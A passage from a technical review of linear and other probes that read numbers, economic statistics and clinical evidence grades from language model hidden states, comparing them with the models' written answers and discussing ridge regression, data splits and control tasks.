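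The choice of token position to probe also depends on the question. Yuchi and colleagues read the size of each number at its own last token, but these readings were too noisy to rank two numbers that differed by less than about 15%. Probes trained directly on the comparison did better, reading the hidden state at the end of the prompt, where the model has processed both numbers.

Middle and later layers usually work best, but the pattern varies. In Llama-2-7B, Zhu and colleagues found that the first layer mostly reflected how many digits a number had. The probe's readings were close to the true values at layer 10 and noisier in late layers. Buckmann and colleagues saw only small differences between layers for economic statistics, apart from worse results at layer 5, the earliest they tried. In *Inside the Scorer*, information about essay scores usually faded towards the final layer.

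When a researcher compares 32 layers, the best one will score well partly by luck, so the researcher should choose the layer on one set of cases and report its accuracy on another. Yuchi and colleagues used 8,000 number pairs for training, 1,600 for choosing the layer and 1,600 for the final test.

### Logarithms and other transformations

County populations range from hundreds to millions. A probe that minimises squared error on the raw numbers will mostly fit the largest counties, because a 10% error is 100,000 people in a county of a million but only 100 in a county of a thousand. The two errors are the same size on a logarithmic scale.

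Logarithms do not work for negative numbers, such as a firm's losses. For skewed variables with negative values, Buckmann and colleagues took the cube root and kept the sign, so that −8 becomes −2 and 1,000 becomes 10. They did not transform unemployment rates or life expectancy, which cover a narrow range.

A very good fit on a logarithmic scale can still leave noticeable errors in the original units. Yuchi and colleagues convert the typical error back with the formula

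relative error = 2^(median of |predicted log₂ − true log₂|) − 1

For Mistral-7B on the artificial number pairs, the probe explained more than 99.8% of the variation in the logarithms, but its median error was still about 2.3%. On numbers from scientific papers, the median error was 19%.

### Ridge regression

Most of the probes described so far use ridge regression, which finds the weights w and the intercept b that minimise

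Σ (yᵢ − b − w·hᵢ)² + λ Σ wⱼ²

Here hᵢ is the hidden state for case i, and yᵢ is its label after any transformation. The product w·hᵢ multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. The first sum is the squared error of the probe's predictions. The second sum grows with the size of the weights, and the penalty λ sets how much this sum counts. The intercept carries no penalty, so the probe can match the average label whatever the value of λ.

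The penalty is necessary because a hidden state contains far more numbers than there are labels. With 50 labelled counties and 4,096 weights, infinitely many combinations of weights fit the training labels perfectly, and most predict new counties badly. The penalty favours small weights, which depend less on chance patterns in the 50 counties. In the Bank of England work, 50 labels were enough to make the probe more accurate than the written answers on nearly all variables.

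A tiny example shows what the penalty costs. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, centred so that its average is zero, and three towns have the values −1, 0 and 1. Their populations are 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000, so the labels are the base-10 logarithms 4, 5 and 6. The intercept is the average label, 5. With one coordinate, the best weight is

w = Σ hᵢ(yᵢ − 5) / (Σ hᵢ² + λ)

With a penalty of 1, this is (1 + 0 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 2/3.

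| Hidden coordinate | True population | Predicted logarithm | Predicted population |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10,000 | 4.33 | about 21,500 |
| 0 | 100,000 | 5 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 5.67 | about 464,000 |

The hidden coordinate contains the population exactly, so without the penalty the weight would be 1 and every prediction would be correct. With the penalty, the probe predicts less than half the population of the largest town and twice that of the smallest. A researcher who compared the probe's prediction for the largest town with a model's written answer of "900,000" would wrongly conclude that the hidden state was less accurate.

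*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the general formula for this bias:

bias = [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX − I]θ

X is the table of hidden states, θ is the true weights, and I is the identity matrix. In the example, XᵀX is 2 and θ is 1, so the bias is 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. The predictions still put the three towns in the correct order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. With thousands of coordinates, ridge regression shrinks some directions more than others, so the order can change too.

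### Setting the penalty and splitting the cases

A penalty of 1 can be strong or weak, depending on the data. If the hidden coordinate in the example ran from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1, a probe fitted with the same penalty would predict about 989,000 people for the largest town. Including each town a hundred times in the original data would have the same effect. Penalties from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues used 0.1, Yuchi and colleagues used 1, and *Activations as Features* (2025), which predicts essay scores from the outputs of attention heads, used 0.01.

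*RAPTOR* (2026), a method for fitting probes that classify, puts every coordinate on a common scale so that a few highly variable coordinates do not dominate the choice of penalty. It computes the scale from the training cases alone to keep information about the test cases out of the probe. It then chooses a separate penalty for each model, layer and concept.

The standard way to choose the penalty is cross-validation. The researcher divides the training cases into, say, five parts, fits the probe on four of them with each candidate penalty, and measures the error on the fifth. The researcher repeats this until each part has been held out once, then picks the penalty with the lowest average error. The test cases must not be used to choose the penalty. *Inside the Scorer* leaves out one essay for each test and chooses the penalty again using only the remaining essays.

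Related cases should stay on the same side of the split. Counties in one state share laws, industries and a state name in the prompt. If half of California's counties were in the training set, a probe could learn California's average unemployment rate and use it to score better on the other half. Buckmann and colleagues therefore kept all counties of a state together and grouped EU regions by country.

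A probe may also depend on how a quantity is written. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary decimals and tested it on scientific notation, it explained 0.56 of the variation (R²). A probe trained on scientific notation and tested on decimals explained 0.34. A probe trained on both notations did almost perfectly on both. Tests on random labels can show whether a probe is flexible enough to fit anything, but they would not reveal this dependence on notation.

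### From linear probes to waves

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues made 9,000 addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and trained ridge probes to predict the base-2 logarithms of the numbers. "Linearly" in their title means that the probe uses a weighted sum, not that 10, 20 and 30 are equally spaced. Small neural networks did no better than the linear probes.

They used two kinds of target in one experiment. The labels were the numbers in the question for hidden states at those numbers, and the sum the model went on to write, whether or not it was correct, for the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Adding the direction of the probe for the written sum to Mistral-7B's hidden states in layers 14 to 19 then made the model write a larger sum in 73% of cases. For 2,936 + 3,519, the answer rose from 6,455 to 12,515.

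A probe may read a value that the model does not use to produce its answer. In the problem 5,678 + 1,234, the researchers replaced the hidden state at the digit 7 with one from the number 9,999. The model answered 6,932, which is 5,698 + 1,234, so the replacement changed only that digit, even though a probe at that position reads the whole number so far, 567. Replacing the hidden states of ordinary words after the number had almost no effect, although a probe could read the number there too.

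Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argue that the low precision of these probes was due to the probes themselves. Some researchers had instead concluded that models store numbers only roughly. The paper studies models with 1 to 72 billion parameters that have a single token for each number from 0 to 999. It reads the input embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. The probe is designed to detect waves of different lengths in these embeddings. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it identifies the last digit but not the size of the number. Several waves together identify the number.

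This probe recovered the exact number almost every time in most models and did better than linear and logarithmic probes in all of them. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* extends the result to later layers, where wave probes were more than 80% accurate in all but two cases. Both results show that a linear probe can miss information that the hidden state contains. They don't contradict the earlier measurements, which concerned numbers of up to 10 digits spread over several tokens.

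The wave probe did badly on OLMo 2 32B, whose number embeddings do not form clear waves. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so it evidently represents numbers in some form that the probe cannot read.

### Forecasting the number a model is about to write

Piskorz and colleagues give the fullest example of a probe trained on a model's own outputs. They gave Llama-2-7B series of 3 to 40 numbers, each ending with a comma so that the model would continue with the next value. The series came from sine waves, other curves and random noise. For each series, they sampled 100 continuations and took the greedy answer. They then trained the probe to predict the greedy answer, or the mean or median of the 100 samples, from the last eight layers' hidden states at the final comma, 32,768 numbers in all.

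The numbers ranged from thousandths to thousands, so the researchers split the task in two. One small network predicts the order of magnitude m, and another predicts the scaled value r, where

m = ⌊log₁₀|y|⌋ and y = r × 10ᵐ

For 347, m is 2 and r is 3.47. The final prediction is an average over the three most likely orders of magnitude, weighted by their probabilities. If the first network gives 90% to hundreds and 10% to tens, and the second predicts 350 for hundreds and 90 for tens, the result is 0.9 × 350 + 0.1 × 90 = 324.

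The probe got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time and clearly beat simple baselines. On series between −1 and 1, its mean squared error for the average of the samples was 0.006, compared with 0.035 for the best baseline (the average of the input series) and 0.087 for repeating the last value. A plain network of similar size had an error of 0.009. For the greedy answer, training the plain network on logarithms raised its error from 0.026 to 0.040. The two-part probe had errors of 0.007 to 0.009 on four other language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

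These errors may be somewhat too low. The researchers cut many stretches from each artificial series and split them at random, so overlapping stretches could end up in both the training and the test set.

**Reading the spread.** A second version of the probe predicts quantiles of the model's samples, such as the value that 95% of them fall below. It learns from the pinball loss, which for a quantile level τ, a prediction q and a sample y is

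loss = max(τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y))

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for a prediction that is too low by 1 and 0.05 for one that is too high by 1. Raising the prediction slightly therefore reduces the total loss until samples below it outnumber samples above it by 19 to 1, which is the 95% point. The interval between the 5% and 95% points should contain 90% of the samples.

On the artificial series, the 50% intervals contained 48–53% of the model's samples, the 90% intervals about 91% and the 95% intervals 95–96%. This test measures how many of the model's samples fall inside the intervals, not how many of the true next values do, so if the model's forecasts were all far too high, the intervals could pass and still contain none of the true values.

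**Transfer to real data.** The researchers then used about 45,000 sequences from 31 real datasets, on subjects such as air passengers and births, and varied how closely the training data resembled the test data.

| Training data | Samples inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Random 80% of the real sequences | 88.5% |
| Real sequences from other datasets | 82.1% |
| Artificial series only | 67.7% |

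The fall from 88.5% to 82.1% comes from keeping related cases apart. Piskorz and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difficulty to scale, since some real values were as large as 10¹³. The probe trained on artificial series had no category for values above the ten thousands.

The hidden states before the first digit contain enough information to predict both the average and the spread of the model's answers, even though the model has not yet computed the later digits.

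But the labels were the model's own answers, so a perfect probe would be exactly as wrong about the next value as those answers are. Piskorz and colleagues measured both against the true next value, again on series between −1 and 1:

| Quantity | Mean squared error of the model's outputs | Mean squared error of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 0.0668 | 0.0652 |
| Mean of 100 samples | 0.0555 | 0.0562 |
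| Median of 100 samples | 0.0553 | 0.0561 |

The probe for the mean has an error 16% lower than the greedy answer. The average of the model's own samples does just as well, so the difference comes from relying on a single greedy answer, not from a verbalisation gap. The probe is faster, taking 0.034 seconds compared with 1.59 seconds for one sample and 3.28 for a hundred, and is about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 samples. A probe would show that the hidden state holds more than the model can say only if it came closer to the truth than the full set of samples, and this one does not.

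## Measured gaps for magnitudes and economic statistics

In two studies, probes trained on true values were usually more accurate than the models' written answers. Yuchi and colleagues asked models which of two numbers is larger, and Buckmann and colleagues asked for economic figures about regions and firms. Both studies compared the probe with a single written answer per question, so they do not show how much of the gap averaging many sampled answers would close.

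### Comparing numbers in two notations

Yuchi and colleagues generated 11,200 pairs of numbers with 2 to 9 digits and wrote one number in each pair in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. To get a written answer, they showed the model a solved example, which asked whether 9.9 × 10² or 100 is larger and gave the answer 9.9 × 10², and then asked the same question about a new pair. For the probes, they left out the example.

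The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test pairs for the seven open models. The last two columns give the accuracy of the written answers after further training on the same task, the first with ordinary training and the second with an added "probe loss".

| Model | Written answer | Probe | Written, after fine-tuning | Written, after fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
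| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

Before any further training, the probes were on average 39 percentage points more accurate than the written answers. The gap was widest for long numbers, because written accuracy generally fell as the numbers grew and the probes' accuracy did not.

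The closed model GPT-4.1 wrote the right answer 94.19% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini did so 92.12% of the time. Both were about as accurate as the small models' probes. Yuchi and colleagues could not probe GPT-4.1, but even a perfect probe would beat its written answers by less than 6 percentage points.

### How much depends on the prompt

Yuchi and colleagues found that the small models answered every question correctly when both numbers were in the same notation, so the models can compare numbers and write down the result. They have difficulty only when the notations differ.

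Part of the gap also comes from the solved example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both tend to name the second number, which by itself produces a score of about 50%. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B switched to naming the number in the other position every time, so it was copying the position of the example's answer regardless of the numbers. The researchers describe the original example as having its answer in second place, but the printed prompt has it in first place. The probes used a prompt with no example, so this bias could lower only the written scores.

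More examples helped every model, with little further gain after about five. When Yuchi and colleagues alternated the position of the right answer in these examples, the position bias disappeared in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B but remained in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The researchers still base their main results on prompts with one example, arguing that basic numeracy should not need more. The 50–70% range therefore understates how well these models can answer in writing.

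Models had trouble comparing two numbers that differed by less than about 7%, whatever the prompt. The small models were near chance even with several examples, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were right 75–85% of the time.

The probes have a similar weakness, because their accuracy depends on the text they were trained on. They transfer poorly between notations, as described earlier, and the Mistral-7B probe's median error in recovering a number's size rose from 2.3% with one fixed prompt to 19.06% on scientific papers. Many errors on the papers must have been much larger, because the probe explained only 51% of the variation in the logarithms. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that a model may represent numbers in papers in different ways because they play many roles, such as dates, measurements and statistics.

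Training on ordinary text may produce a more general probe. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, probes trained on arithmetic prompts for Llama 3.2 1B did poorly on numbers in prose, while probes trained on prose worked on both. The 2.3% figure therefore shows how precisely a probe can read numbers in a familiar template, but is little evidence of how precisely it can read them in general text.

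### Errors in the comparison itself

A wrong written answer may also reflect how the model compared the numbers. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A rough method that weighs the larger numeral against the larger unit fitted the models' answers better than exact conversion to a common unit. The two cues conflict in this example because 110 is the larger numeral but the metre is the larger unit.

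The researchers measured how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one length to the other and tried to predict that preference. Among pairs that differed by less than a factor of about 1.6, the true difference in length explained 2% of the variation in preferences. Two facts alone, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76%.

They then replaced parts of the hidden state with values taken from other questions. Replacing the parts that track the difference between numerals and the difference between units changed the answers as predicted. Replacing the parts that track the two converted lengths also did so more often than chance, but less reliably. The hidden state seems to contain the converted lengths to some extent, while the answer depends more on the rough cues.

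A similar shortcut could explain both the errors on 5.7 × 10² and 580 and the probes' success, though Sasaki and colleagues did not test scientific notation. The logarithm of 5.7 × 10² is the logarithm of 5.7 plus twice the logarithm of 10. If the hidden state holds these two parts separately, a probe can add them with the right weights even if the model never does. The model would then have the information needed for the right answer, but it would not have computed that answer and failed to report it.

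### Fine-tuning with a probe loss

Yuchi and colleagues next used ordinary fine-tuning to train the models to write the right answer, with the same 8,000 pairs they had used to train the probes. This raised average written accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. Most of the original gap therefore disappeared once the models, like the probes, had been trained on labelled pairs.

In another version, they trained the model and a probe together. The quantity to minimise was

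total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 × probe loss

The language-model loss is high when the model gives the correct written answer a low probability. The probe loss is high when a probe about nine tenths of the way through the layers wrongly predicts which number is larger. Reducing the probe loss also changes the model's weights, so its hidden states separate the two cases more clearly.

With the probe loss, average written accuracy reached 94.8%, 3.22 points above ordinary fine-tuning. The study's abstract describes the 3.22 points as a gain over the base models, but that gain is 37.5 points. About half of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and without it the average gain is 1.9 points. Llama-2-7B hardly changed, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.6 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance on 1,600 test pairs.

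Yuchi and colleagues take the gain as evidence that better internal representations cause better answers. The experiment is consistent with that, but the gain could also come from extra training. The probe loss teaches the model the correct comparison a second time, from the same labels, which could improve the written answers even if the model never used the information that the probe reads. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to change the hidden states while the model was answering. They acknowledge that they did not do this, and that probing a model's representations does not show whether the model uses them.

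Cacioli pushed hidden states along a direction that tracks magnitude and measured the effect on the model's comparisons. In early layers, the effect was 4.1 times that of pushing along random directions. In later layers, where the hidden states ordered numbers by size most clearly, it was only 1.2 times. The layers where a probe finds the clearest order may therefore have little influence on the answer.

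Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, examined six ways of helping models add numbers longer than those in their training. Many extended the range of correct answers, but none stopped accuracy from collapsing sharply on longer numbers. The results suggest that favourable representations are not enough for a model to apply a rule reliably to new problems.

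### Economic figures for regions and firms

A model can compare two numbers using only the prompt, but to give a county's median rent it has to rely on what it learned in training. Buckmann and colleagues tested 46 statistics of this second kind across 3,142 US counties, 401 German districts, 374 UK districts, 244 EU regions and 1,986 listed US firms. The regional figures are from 2019 and the company figures from 2022, so all predate the models' training cut-offs.

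Their main model, Llama 3 8B, completed sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". The probe was the 25th-layer ridge regression described earlier. For regions, the researchers tested it on states or countries that were not in its training data. They repeated the whole procedure 25 times with different splits.

By Spearman correlation with the true values, the probe did better on 39 of the 46 statistics and the written answers on 6, with one tie. The following examples show the range:

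| Statistic | Written answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy, EU regions | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Population, US counties | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Average house price, UK districts | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Two-bedroom rent, US counties | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Return on assets, US firms | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| School leavers qualified for university, German districts | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Cost-to-revenue ratio, US firms | −0.03 | 0.60 |
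| Investment per employee, German districts | −0.05 | 0.12 |

The probe's advantage grows as the written answers get worse. But neither method worked well for investment per employee, so the hidden state probably contains little about that statistic.

**Why written answers do well on common figures.** Llama 3 8B wrote the exact population of many counties, particularly large ones. Population figures often appear next to place names in text, and a model that has memorised one can reproduce it digit by digit. A linear probe cannot do this because it computes a smooth estimate from one weighted sum. Its estimates were close to the true values but not exact.

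Five of the six statistics on which written answers did better are populations, unemployment rates or life expectancies. The sixth is the price-to-book ratio of US firms, which compares a firm's market value with the value in its accounts. Both correlations for that ratio were below 0.4. The test on EU regions was also difficult for the probe because it had to estimate unemployment in countries for which it had no examples. Its correlation varied from 0.52 to 0.82 between splits, while the written answers, which needed no examples, had a correlation of 0.88.

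For less common statistics, the model's written answers clustered on a few values. In an extreme case, it gave every German district the same number of hospital beds per 1,000 people. The model usually wrote several different values within a state, so the clusters were not simply state averages. The probe also did more than distinguish rich states from poor ones. In most states with at least 50 counties, it ranked the counties within the state better than the written answers did, except by population.

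Rounding alone cannot explain the largest gaps. If a model sorted districts correctly into a few groups, the correlation would still be fairly high. But the correlation for school leavers was 0.07, so the written answers kept almost none of the true order. Averaging many sampled answers might separate districts that share a written value, but it would help less where the model's answers are barely related to the true values.

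**Model size.** Buckmann and colleagues also tested models with 1, 3.8 and 70 billion parameters on the US counties and firms. The probe's correlation rose steadily with model size, while that of the written answers rose less consistently. The probe's correlation was higher by an average of 16 percentage points for the 8-billion and 70-billion models, and by more for the two smaller models. The 70-billion result may understate the gap because, to save memory, the researchers took the hidden states from a heavily compressed copy of the model but the written answers from the full version.

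### How many labels the probe needs

The main tests used about 80% of the cases for training, far more than a researcher would normally have for a missing statistic, so Buckmann and colleagues repeated them with small training sets. With only 25 labelled cases, the probe beat the written answers on most statistics, by an average of 5 percentage points. They drew the 25 cases at random many times, so the result does not depend on one lucky draw.

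A small network trained only on the other statistics in a dataset usually estimated a new statistic less accurately than the written answers did. This suggests that hidden states do not encode all statistics in the same way, which would have let a probe estimate a new one without labels. The researchers also trained on the same statistic from other places, using unemployment in the UK and Europe to estimate unemployment in US counties. These estimates were also worse than the written answers on average, sometimes by a large margin.

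These failures limit what we can conclude from a successful probe. The hidden states contain information about many statistics, but no single readout extracts whichever one is named in the prompt. The probe learns where to find a particular statistic, and its units and scale, from the training labels.

The network outperformed the written answers by 7.2 percentage points on average once the researchers added those answers as labels for the new statistic. A network trained on wrong labels can produce estimates that are more accurate than the labels, because it tends to learn broad patterns before it memorises individual errors. If the model wrote rents that were too high for some counties and too low for similar ones, the network would learn values in between. To stop the network from copying the errors, the researchers trained it for only 20 passes through the data and randomly switched off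 half of its first layer at each step.

This result is relevant to the objection that probes, unlike written answers, receive labels. However, the comparison still involved some labels, because the network had true values for other statistics about the same places.

Labels from a higher geographical level can also help. The researchers trained probes on figures for the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, then used them to estimate county figures. The probes were more accurate than the written county figures for most statistics, but for population they did worse than random guessing. In a separate test, adding information from the hidden states to standard methods for filling in missing data reduced the average error for US counties by 14%. Both uses suit statistics that nobody has published at the required level, so a model cannot have memorised them.

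### Reasoning before the answer

All the written answers so far came without a long chain of reasoning. Buckmann and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, with Qwen 2.5 32B, the model it was built from. Because long reasoning takes a lot of compute, they used samples of 500 counties or firms for each statistic. The median answer took 1,767 tokens for QwQ and 8 for Qwen 2.5.

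QwQ's reasoning did not consistently improve on Qwen 2.5's answers, though it helped QwQ do much better on the three county statistics where those answers were worst. A probe on Qwen 2.5's hidden states, read before the model had written anything, did better than both models' answers on most statistics.

One of QwQ's answers suggests why. Its reasoning followed a sensible plan but started from unreliable values. When asked about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, QwQ first gave the 2019 national rate as about 3–4% and later as about 1.8%. It also raised the possibility that Hurricane Sandy, which struck in 2012, was still affecting the figures.

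Newer models gain much more from reasoning on calculations. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports how often written results were correct to 15 significant digits:

| Model and task | Little or no reasoning | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, addition | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5, multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5, standard deviation | 3.8% | 34.4% |
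| Gemini 2.5 Pro, multiplication | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1, multiplication | 20.2% | 63.6% |

A model can do long multiplication by writing down each step and building on it, but it has no such procedure for recalling the median rent in a particular county. This may be why reasoning helped QwQ less.

Reasoning can still help models recall facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked simple factual questions of three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that they almost never produced with it off, even in 100 attempts. The gain was larger for the weaker models.

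Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation alone. When researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Real reasoning helped more, largely because the model recalled related facts as it reasoned. When those facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be wrong, a risk that QwQ's shifting mortgage rates illustrate.

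### Larger models

The largest current models still give inaccurate local statistics. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) asked models for figures about US counties and counted an answer as correct if it was within 2% of the true value. Without web search, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 12.8% correct. GPT-4.1 got 6.2% without web search and 15.5% with it. Among the Qwen3 models, accuracy rose only from 3.1% with 8 billion parameters to 6.6% with 235 billion.

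This is a much stricter test than a rank correlation. If a county's unemployment rate is 4%, an answer of 4.1% counts as wrong, even though such answers could rank the counties almost perfectly. Gao and colleagues attribute the low scores to the architecture of language models. But written answers alone cannot show whether a model lacks a figure or has information about it that it fails to write.

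Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these cases without access to hidden states. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the text leading up to each fact. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it. They then asked the model four ordinary questions about the fact. Two of these reversed it, for example by asking which band first played at a given club instead of where the band first played.

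GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. The difference between encoding and knowing is wider because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The benchmark covers many kinds of facts and leaves out those that change over time, so its percentages do not apply to unemployment rates or rents.

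The evidence suggests that the gap is narrower for widely quoted figures, for comparisons by models such as GPT-4.1, and for calculations that a model can work through in steps. For obscure local statistics, the gap was still large at 70 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same comparison for the largest models. Reasoning also makes the gap harder to measure. Buckmann and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the question, but a reasoning model produces hundreds or thousands more hidden states before it answers. Sasaki and colleagues excluded such models from their study because relevant information may be spread over many of these positions, with no obvious place to put a probe.

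## Testing whether the gap belongs to the model or to the probe

A probe that beats a model's written answers may have learned the task from its labels, even if the model never computed the quantity. Hidden states preserve much of the prompt's wording, so if well-supported medical claims tend to use certain words, a probe can learn to grade the claims well by detecting those words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation keeps everything in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. The gap would then measure how much the probe gained from its labels and reveal little about the model.

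### Grading clinical evidence

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) applies most of the available tests to one problem. The study covers 20,611 short medical claims and 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each claim has a grade of high, moderate, low or very low for how strongly the evidence supports it. The models had to write one of these grades, with either no examples or eight. The probe was a linear classifier, trained on 14,425 labelled claims, that read the hidden state at each claim's last token.

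For each grade, Tayebi Arasteh measured how well the probe separated claims with that grade from all the others, then averaged the four AUROCs. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is guessing, the median across the models was 71.8. The table compares the probe with the written grades on 3,093 test claims, using medians over the models whose written grades were usable. Without examples, six models' grades were unusable because the models ignored the format or gave almost every claim the same grade.

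| | Probe | Written, no examples | Written, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 47.1 | 22.2 | 21.8 |
| Spearman correlation with the true grade | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

Random guessing among four grades would be right 25% of the time, so the written grades were at chance. A program that always answered "low" would be right 48.5% of the time, because nearly half the test claims have that grade. That is slightly more accurate than the probe and much more accurate than the written grades.

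The labels also follow a convention that the models had no access to. About 96% of the graded claims come from Trialstreamer, a database of automatically scored clinical trial reports. Tayebi Arasteh graded these trials relative to each other, labelling the top band "moderate", the middle band "low" and the bottom band "very low". A model that rated a typical randomised trial as moderate evidence would usually be wrong by this standard, while the probe could learn the standard from its labels. This helps explain the low written accuracy, but not the rank correlations, which a shift in the scale would not change.

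### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest check is to shuffle the labels among the training claims and fit the probe again. In the clinical study, this lowered the median AUROC to 44.8, so the original score did not come from a fitting procedure that finds a pattern in any labels. But shuffling does not answer the main objection, that the probe may be predicting grades from the words in the claims, because it removes the link between grades and words along with any other link the probe could have used.

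Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

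| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network can memorise nearly all the random labels. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the hidden states than the linear probe's.

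*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the method because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in a control task, which makes the task unlike language and ideal for a probe that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that got 74% of the random labels right, which made it look unselective even though the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due only to the probe, since the representation may contribute too.

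Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the field, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. They also need adapting for numbers. If every county had a random unemployment rate, no probe could predict the rate of a county it had never seen, so the control would add nothing to shuffled labels. A more useful version would assign one random rate to all the counties in a state and hold some of those counties out for the test set. The probe's accuracy would then measure how well it can predict the rate by recognising the state.

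Researchers can also compare a probe with random directions in the hidden states. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) runs this control and one with random labels, and divides by the spread of each control's scores. For example, if random directions have an average AUROC of 0.50, a probe at 0.65 is unremarkable when their standard deviation is 0.10, but far outside the range of chance when it is 0.02.

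### Baselines that read only the words

A researcher can test whether a probe relies on wording by training a classifier on the same labels without using the language model. Tayebi Arasteh's classifier used weighted counts of words and short strings of characters. Its AUROC was 78.9, higher than the probe's on any of the 22 models. The best probe, on the smallest model, reached 75.7.

Adding the hidden states to this word-based classifier lowered its AUROC by 5.6 points on average and did not improve it for any model. Extra information cannot make the best possible classifier worse, so the drop probably means that this classifier fitted chance patterns in the thousands of added inputs. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In another test, on pairs of claims with different grades, the word-based score ordered the pair correctly 8 to 9 percentage points more often than the probe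 did, whether or not the two claims had similar wording.

The probe's score may contain some signal that the word-based score lacks. After the part predictable from the word-based score was removed, it still had a rank correlation of 0.114 with the true grade. Tayebi Arasteh reports that this was not significant in any of the models, which is surprising because the standard error of such a correlation is normally about 0.02 with 3,093 claims. The probe also beat a classifier based on claim length, cautious wording and word frequency by 11.3 points. Within a single source of claims, its median AUROC was 59.9. Hidden states therefore contain information beyond a claim's length, tone or origin, but they add little to what its vocabulary already provides.

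The results across model sizes support the same conclusion. In the Qwen3 family, the probe's AUROC fell from 75.7 at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.4 at 14 billion, and was 72.5 at 32 billion. Knowledge of medical evidence should increase with model size, as the probe's accuracy on economic statistics did. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models rely more on surface patterns of words, which a linear probe can read directly. The probe could also cause part of the decline, since larger models have longer hidden states and the study used the same penalty for every model.

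A model may still represent the quantity even if a word-based baseline performs well, because the model could reach similar grades by a different method. To find out whether it uses the words or the quantity, researchers need cases where the words suggest the wrong grade.

### Misleading words and missing premises

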